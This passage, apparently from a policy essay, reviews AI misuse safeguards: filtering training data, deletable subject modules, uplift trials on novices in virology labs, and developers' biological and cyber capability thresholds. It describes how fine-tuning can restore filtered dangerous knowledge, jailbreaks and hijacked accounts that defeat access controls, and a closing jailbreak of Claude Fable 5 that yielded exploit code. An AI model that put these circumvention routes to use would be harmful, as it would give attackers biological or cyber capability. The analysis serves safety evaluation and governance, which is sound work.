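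An attacker has to pay for the total computation, which clearly rose with model size in the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Restoring the capability to a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $7,900 if it took the same 1.31 billion tokens, and about $79,000 if it took ten times as many. Zhang's graduate researcher, who has less than $1,000, could not afford either amount, but the adversary with a seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could. These figures extrapolate a long way from a result in protein models. Rathi and Radford raise the opposite possibility, that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses.

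### Removable parameters

Filtering training data gives everyone the same weakened model. A developer who wants to offer virology capability to vetted laboratories but not to the public has to train two models, and offering five combinations of abilities takes five models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose producing all of these versions from a single training run by confining each sensitive ability to parameters that the developer can delete.

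The model has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. Labels on the training text determine which parameters change. When the text is about virology, for example, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The training software always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only about half the time, so much of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the software adjusts the core and occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer deletes the modules that a given group of users should not have.

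Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module weakened the model in that subject about as much as filtering would have, and left its ability in the other subjects largely intact. The results were similar in models with up to 5 billion parameters. When only some of the sensitive text was labeled, the modules worked far better than filtering, which matters because no developer can label everything correctly.

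Neither method removes much when a subject overlaps heavily with other subjects. In an experiment with children's stories, the team deleted the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61 per cent of its training, compared with 65 per cent for a filtered model. Most of a story about a deadline is plain English, which the core needs for other stories too.

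The recovery test was also undemanding. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that one with much more data or computation could partly restore the ability even in a filtered model. Their results are good evidence that deleting a module does more than hide an ability, but they do not show that the ability would be harder to restore in a published core than in a filtered model. The method has a clearer advantage for hosted models, where the developer can keep the modules and switch them on for approved users.

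### Data, skill and looking things up

The estimates in dollars cover only computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

How much the data costs depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left the cost of finding viral proteins out of their estimate, because public databases contain most of the ones they used. For text about biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues think good data may become the main bottleneck, and they did not publish the documents their filter removed. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless. A dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how good it would need to be.

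The protein experiments give some support to controlling data. When the team removed only some virus families from the training data, the model became worse mainly at those families, and its knowledge of other viruses did little to fill the gap. Someone without the missing sequences would therefore have trouble restoring the ability. But fine-tuning the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no virus filter would remove, closed 63 per cent of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33 per cent on a separate set that was less similar to the fine-tuning data.

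A low recovery cost also helps legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory that needs a model with knowledge of viruses can restore that knowledge for the same $79 as an attacker. If both can afford the computing, the main difference between them is access to the data, which is one reason some researchers want controls on the most hazardous pathogen data.

Skill is a weaker barrier than data, since AI agents may come to do more of the engineering. A user may not need to fine-tune a model if it can look up what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the questions. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly under fine-tuning, prevented the models from using the summaries. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack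 than either did alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning and look-up together.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is a sentence in a published summary, but less so when someone has to combine several technical papers and apply them to a failed experiment, which is where a capable model might help a novice most. For hosted models, they suggest that the developer could leave the knowledge out of the model and restore it only for trusted users, by letting them connect the model to a restricted library.

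Filtering also suits some kinds of ability better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive language. Hacking may also be a poor fit, because Claude Mythos Preview's skill at it apparently came from general improvements, which a developer cannot filter out without making the model a worse programmer. Roland and colleagues did isolate cybersecurity, but they used academic papers and measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could hack.

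## Do people with a model do better at the task?

Dangerous knowledge in a model, whether the developer left it in or an attacker put it back, matters only if it helps someone do something they could not have done otherwise. Tests of the model alone cannot show whether it does, so researchers run uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who do not.

### How an uplift trial works

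In a typical trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups that do the same task. The control group has only the internet, while the other group also has one or more models. The people judging the results do not know who had a model. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be much alike, so a large difference in their results is good evidence that the model caused it.

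Researchers often report how many times higher the success rate was in the group with the model, which can mislead when few people succeed. Suppose two groups of 100 people try to repair an old clock, one with a model and one without. If 2 people succeed without the model and 4 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, just as it would if the numbers were 40 and 80. But in the first case the difference is only two people, who may have succeeded because they were already good with their hands.

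Some studies compare odds, the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, instead of success rates. The two comparisons give similar answers when success is rare, but they differ more as success becomes common. If the success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, it becomes 1.6 times as high, while the odds rise from 1 to 4 and become four times as high.

### Plans on paper

In the earliest studies, people had to find information or write plans. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots led students without scientific training to dual-use information. The exercise had no control group, so it was unclear what the students would have found with a search engine.

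The American research organisation RAND (2024) randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. If the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND saw would occur about 64 per cent of the time. RAND concluded that language models did not substantially increase the risk from attack planning. A study with 15 teams could easily have missed a moderate effect, however, and RAND wanted to repeat the work with more models and more researchers. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

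Anthropic reported more uplift in 2025, when it tested novices with Claude 3.7 and then Claude 4 on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This uplift contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that even the best plan from the early work contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) call the 2025 uplift notable and criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

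### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home.

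The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used a modified virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The study also included a preliminary exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a separate task in measuring RNA. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included items they didn't need.

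Seventy-seven people could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some answers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant, although the difference in growing cells was nearly so, with 68.8 per cent succeeding with models and 55.3 per cent without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent), but this comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, so the groups are not fully randomised. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

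The group with models got further through the tasks, even when its members did not finish them. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who starts a task early is likely to be ahead at several later steps too. In a statistical analysis that treated the steps as a sequence, the probability that the models gave some benefit was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

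Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think less of them, while people without became more convinced that a model would have helped. One reason for the disappointment, based on the chat records, is that the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task, though they gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often.

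### Four successes against five

The difference between the control group's success rate of 6.6 per cent and the 5.2 per cent among people with models does not show that the models hindered them. If two more people with models had finished, their rate would have been 7.8 per cent, nearly a fifth higher than the control group's. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

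Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence against the increase the team had assumed, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

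The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which assumes that the tasks have something in common. They estimated that people with an AI model are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. If 10 per cent of novices could do a task unaided, about 14 per cent could do it with a model. The team devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison registered in advance. It is still the best available estimate of how much the models of 2025 helped novices in the laboratory. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, published by Active Site, which ran the trial, also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

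Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He also values the control group's score, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. A future trial that finds an increase of, for example, 15 percentage points will now be easier to interpret. The danger may not rise in proportion to the uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. Presumably they think that much of what prevents an outbreak has little to do with laboratory skill.

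### Novices at a computer

The same month, a team led by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio published much more striking results for work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave participants eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and up to 13 hours for the longest.

The study had two parts. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design problems. Each usually did one problem, either with models or without.

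Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times, and the interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12 and 27 per cent with models. The effect is large by either measure, although the novices still got most answers wrong.

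Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent for novices with models. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, but it may be more realistic than one under equal conditions.

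Models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the score of novices with models. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to score higher, since a beginner who overrules a model on a virology question will usually be wrong. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. But a few participants found questions from that test posted online, and the team stopped collecting data for it early.

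Models did not help on a long virus-design problem, where people without them scored slightly higher (58.2 against 53.4 per cent). All participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, and the team suspects that this removed much of the models' advantage because people no longer had to find the relevant literature. The result is hard to interpret because the team also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer. Still, it is consistent with the idea that a model helps most when a person does not know where to find the information.

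Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants who didn't mention a problem may not have tried anything that would trigger a refusal. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, leaves out overtly hazardous material.

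### Why the two results differ

Both studies relied largely on the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models' age does not explain the difference. Chance does not explain it very well either, because the computer study's interval for the ratio of success rates starts at about 2.4, close to the upper end of the laboratory study's interval for a typical task. However, the computer study's written tests involved only ten people, so its results may not hold for novices in general.

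Most of the difference probably comes from the work itself. A participant can succeed on a written test by copying a correct answer from the model, but laboratory work requires many other things to go right as well. If a job has ten steps and a novice has a 75 per cent chance of getting each one right, only about 6 per cent of novices would finish. A model that raised the chance to 80 per cent at every step would nearly double that figure, to about 11 per cent. Bad advice on a single step could cancel the gain, and the model may have given such advice on the DNA task.

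The difference between written and manual work does not fully explain the results. The attack plans that Gupta and colleagues collected were also written work, but under their strict rule the model gave no material uplift in biology, and experts rated only 19 per cent of the model-assisted biology cases as expert-level instruction. A plan that covers everything from buying equipment to avoiding arrest has no single correct answer that a model can supply, so it is more like laboratory work than a quiz.

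Skill in using AI may also matter. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of general training, and the models could examine photographs of an experiment, but 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture. Some participants in the computer study had tested language models before. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging participants to ask more questions might not have changed much, and they may have needed to know which questions to ask.

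The UK AI Security Institute has reported larger effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, states that models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recovering a virus, and that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. The fivefold figure is about writing protocols and agrees well with Zhang and colleagues' results. The claim about laboratory work means little without a control group's score, because more than half of the novices in Hong and colleagues' control group learned to grow cells using only the internet.

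### Does tacit knowledge still stand in the way?

Many people expected beginners to fail at lab work because they lack tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, traces the idea in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that researchers depend on know-how they pick up through practice and tradition. Common examples are keeping a culture sterile and seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy, which people have traditionally learned by working beside someone who already knows how. If that is the only way to learn these skills, a model that produces text does not remove the main obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that tacit knowledge also makes models harder to evaluate.

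Brent and McKelvey reject this reassurance in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025). They argue that what people call tacit knowledge consists of smaller abilities, such as obtaining materials or carrying out a procedure, and that a model can put much of the guidance for each into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned difficult chemistry from the internet, solving problems as they came up. Brent and McKelvey consider that work more complex than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that weapons development requires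 tacit knowledge.

Breivik's case shows that one determined amateur could build a bomb, but not how many others tried and gave up, since people who fail rarely leave a detailed record. He also had no AI. If the internet was enough for him, his success is evidence against the barrier, but it doesn't show that models lower it. Nobody tried the instructions from the poliovirus conversations in a lab, and a beginner may be unable to carry out instructions that an expert finds accurate.

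Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports each side. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, and the team had expected few novices to manage it. More than half did so without a teacher or a model, which supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people can acquire this kind of skill on their own. But few people completed the whole sequence, and those with models did no better, even though the models were newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can already guide a beginner through such work.

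The trial also suggests that both sides may be wrong about what the barrier is. Participants struggled most with assembling DNA and producing the virus. Much of the trouble in the DNA task was choosing the right fragments and materials. This is explicit knowledge that can be written down, but the models got it wrong. Later models may well get it right, which would remove the barrier without anyone having solved the problem of tacit knowledge.

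The popularity of YouTube suggests that some knowledge that is hard to put into words may still be easy to pass on, since a video can show how to hold a flask in a way that a paragraph cannot. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues tested a system with video and voice in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with no more than ten people. They found its interface less polished than those of ordinary chatbots, and the study was too small to show whether the system helped. Harvard's Belfer Center says that models and biological software can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. The computer study supports that claim for work on paper, but the evidence so far supports only a modest version of it for laboratory work.

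A determined person would also have more time than the trial's participants, who had at most 156 hours and could not practise between sessions. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a lone attacker would have to find and pay for. The tasks were also separate and partly simplified, so even participants who completed the core sequence did not show that they could run such a project from beginning to end.

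### Problems that both trials share

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies in biology, computer security, education and other fields. Two of its co-authors also worked on the laboratory trial, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. Most of the problems the paper describes affect both 2026 studies.

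| Problem | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Models change during the study | GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week | Claude Opus 4 arrived halfway through; 11% of participants used it |
| The control group may use AI anyway | Staff blocked AI tools; 4 of 76 people admitted occasional use | The platform recorded model use, but could not detect it elsewhere |
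| Participants know which group they are in | Yes | Yes |
| Participants differ from real attackers | Mostly undergraduates from the Boston area | Ten people from non-scientific fields, 47 with scientific backgrounds |
| The task covers only part of the work | No buying of materials or setting up a laboratory | No laboratory work |

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model can change during a study without its developer telling anyone. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the team was preparing its study. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until a trial ends. Cheating is also harder to stop than in medicine, because people in the control group can usually find a chatbot to use. Some researchers offer an "amnesty" afterwards, letting participants admit to using AI without penalty so that the team can exclude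 their results.

Other problems would remain even if everyone followed the rules. A trial tests one route to a goal, so finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on another. People also get better at using AI, so repeating a trial of an old model with new participants might produce a different result. Three of the 16 studies the researchers discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, and company reports often omit basic details such as how much time participants had.

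Researchers disagree on the remedy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends giving up on statistical power and describing closely how AI changes what people do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets out 33 guidelines for making such trials more rigorous. Close description explains a good deal, as the chat records about the DNA task show. But Hong and colleagues saw 53 of 77 people learn to grow cells with a model's help, and without a control group they might have attributed most of that success to the model.

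### Newer models and more skilled people

By early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a model released that year. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are well over a year old, and their successors score higher on written tests of virology and troubleshooting. The trial's results can't be used to convert a higher test score into more successes in the laboratory, so they don't show how much a current model would help.

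The more recent trials used written tasks. Gupta and colleagues published theirs in July 2026 but did not name the model. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written planning task with the model, against 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. In an OpenAI trial two years earlier, GPT-4 raised biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

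These results hint that people who already know some biology may gain more from a model than novices do, at least on paper. They can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure.

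He also proposes running a large trial about every six months, because a careful one takes longer than the few weeks companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench test, and adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place. According to METR, the main shortage is of people who can organise such a trial, which took a four-person team more than a year.

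## What test result counts as too much capability?

A careful uplift trial takes longer than most release schedules allow, so companies have to use incomplete evidence, most of it from tests of the model alone, to decide how to release a model. Many developers prepare for that decision by publishing capability thresholds. Anthropic based its first safety policy, in 2023, on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a dangerous level of ability, for example in helping to create biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

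A developer may miss a dangerous ability and release the model with weak safeguards, or it may restrict a model that adds no danger and turn away researchers who have good reasons for asking. One reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives for no longer fixing the deciding tests in advance is that such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative".

How sure a developer should be before it acts depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Stricter safeguards are worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

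p > F ÷ (F + M)

If failing to restrict a dangerous model does 19 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict a model once the probability that it is dangerous passes 5 per cent. It may therefore be right to restrict a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The published thresholds don't give values for this probability or for the harm from either mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how cautious a developer intends to be.

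Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a margin between a model's results and the threshold, wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it could not predict such margins with confidence. Under its current policy, no single score is decisive. The policy calls for a strong argument that the model will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but does not specify which tests will support that argument.

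### The published wording

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table covers biological and chemical weapons and uses Anthropic's July 2026 wording.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model does | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Helps significantly in making or obtaining, and using, a potentially catastrophic weapon | None given |
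| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Gives meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enables a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | None given |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People with low to medium resources | Helps enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Reference scenarios |

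CB-1, High and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same situation, in which someone with little expertise gets help with a known kind of weapon. Anterola and colleagues think a common standard for these levels is possible in principle, but warn that the companies agree only on vague phrases. If a model raised novices' success rate from 6 to 12 per cent, one company might call the help significant and another might not. The upper thresholds are harder to compare because Google DeepMind publishes no equivalent, and OpenAI had not tied Critical to particular published biology tests when Anterola and colleagues wrote.

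Comparing a model with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021 or 2023, rather than with its latest rival keeps small increases in capability from adding up unnoticed. This comparison is hard to make, though, because the control group in an uplift trial searches today's internet.

In computer security, the companies differ even at the lower level. A model reaches OpenAI's High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Because Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the resulting harm, a model could reach High without reaching it. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Anthropic postponed defining one in an earlier policy and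 dropped the category in February 2026.

### When the developer cannot tell

In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that even CB-1 was difficult to apply, writing that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold" (quoted by Anterola and colleagues). CB-2 then covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, produce weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic said that "many models already" gave such help under a literal reading of the text. It considered that reading a poor guide to the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text.

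CB-2 was revised on 26 May. The revision raised the capability required of the model, which must now be able to stand in for a scarce specialist, and lowered the severity required of the weapon, which need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the April wording, that last statement would have come close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold.

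Anthropic had announced the problem before it changed the threshold's wording, and a threshold that many existing models already meet cannot identify a dangerous one. The new wording is also clearer about who gets help and with what. But a company that can change a threshold two weeks before a launch is not much constrained by it, and measuring whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist is no easier than measuring whether it gives significant help.

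The same difficulty affects Anthropic's threshold for models that automate AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later model.

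### Four decisions

The clearest example of precaution is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) covers uplift trials in acquiring a biological weapon, questioning by experts, virology tasks and attempts to get past DNA order screening. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to need ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, so it released the model with them. The evidence did not show that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards, and Anthropic called its decision provisional.

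OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse and act on a computer, as High in biology. It treated GPT-5 the same way soon afterwards, though according to Anterola and colleagues it said that it did not have "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the definition. For both companies, "treated as High" or "ASL-3" describes the safeguards a model received, and is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it sounds. A new model later described as "also High" may be much more capable than the previous one or no more capable at all.

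By September 2026, Anthropic was more definite about the lower threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as having CB-1 abilities but falling short of CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". The evidence on CB-2 includes automated tests of designing RNA sequences and of predicting how the shells of a virus used in gene therapy package their contents. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the report, with some input from outside testers. The evaluator METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's on automated AI research, which has a separate threshold. Later that month, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2.

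GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to reconcile with the published wording. OpenAI rated it Critical in computer security in September 2026. Under the company's April 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can develop working exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Astra did very well on exploit tests, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed in Irregular's outside evaluation. Whether it meets the definition depends largely on how hardened a target has to be, which the definition does not specify. OpenAI released the model that same month, so even the company's highest level leads to restrictions rather than a ban.

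### A threshold with a number

Anterola and colleagues propose a much simpler minimum for computer security. They say every company should strengthen its safeguards if a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a practice network, even once within 100 million tokens. Outsiders can check whether a model has done so, and the rule leaves little room for rewording.

They use two models from April 2026 to show what it would change. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and opened a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for its results to trigger. (Anterola and colleagues credit it with six completions in ten, which belong to a newer version, but the first version's three would count too.) Anthropic still gave the model only to selected partners, a tighter restriction than OpenAI's.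 A developer can evidently be cautious without a threshold, but if it hasn't committed to any restrictions, outsiders can't hold it to them.

The proposed rule would also have flagged Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten attempts. But a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all ten attempts (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35) and passing as safe. More attempts would reduce this risk, at a cost of some tens of dollars each. The rule would soon stop distinguishing between leading models, since several already exceed its threshold.

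Anterola and colleagues could not find an equivalent for biology. Most published tests measure a model's knowledge of concepts and laboratory procedures, and no agreed tests exist for the later, more physical stages. They concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a defensible number.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

A threshold decision does not have to apply to every user. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests in risky areas of biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology, and a similar programme for computer security was due to follow. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through a product that searches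 their code for flaws and suggests fixes.

The classifiers can greatly reduce the capability available to the public. When they blocked a request to the earlier Fable 5, the system passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although Fable 5's underlying model was far better at writing exploits.

The main argument for two versions is that vetting gives the developer information about the user that the text of a request lacks, so the developer can stop attackers without turning away vaccine researchers. Separate versions also let the public use the model for law, medicine or ordinary programming before the developer has worked out how to prevent misuse in biology.

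However, both versions share one set of weights, and a thief who took them would have all the ability without either set of safeguards. Attackers can also hijack vetted users' accounts, and vetted users can pass on what they learn. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, which makes the vetting more important. For everyone else, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5.1's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic also decides who qualifies for vetted access, and it profits from both versions.

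Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate how well verified access would have to work. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They started from about $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide and estimated that public access to a leading model would add about $68 billion. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 68) of what public access allows.

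The figure is only illustrative, because the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. If defenders' AI cancelled the entire increase in common crimes such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain and the target would ease to about 5.5 per cent. Both targets are demanding, and Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any existing programme meets them. Only an audit of mistaken approvals, hijacked accounts and successful jailbreaks could show whether a company meets either target.

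### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company by letter that it would need a licence to export either model or to give access to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in *The Straits Times*, quotes the letter.

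The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive.

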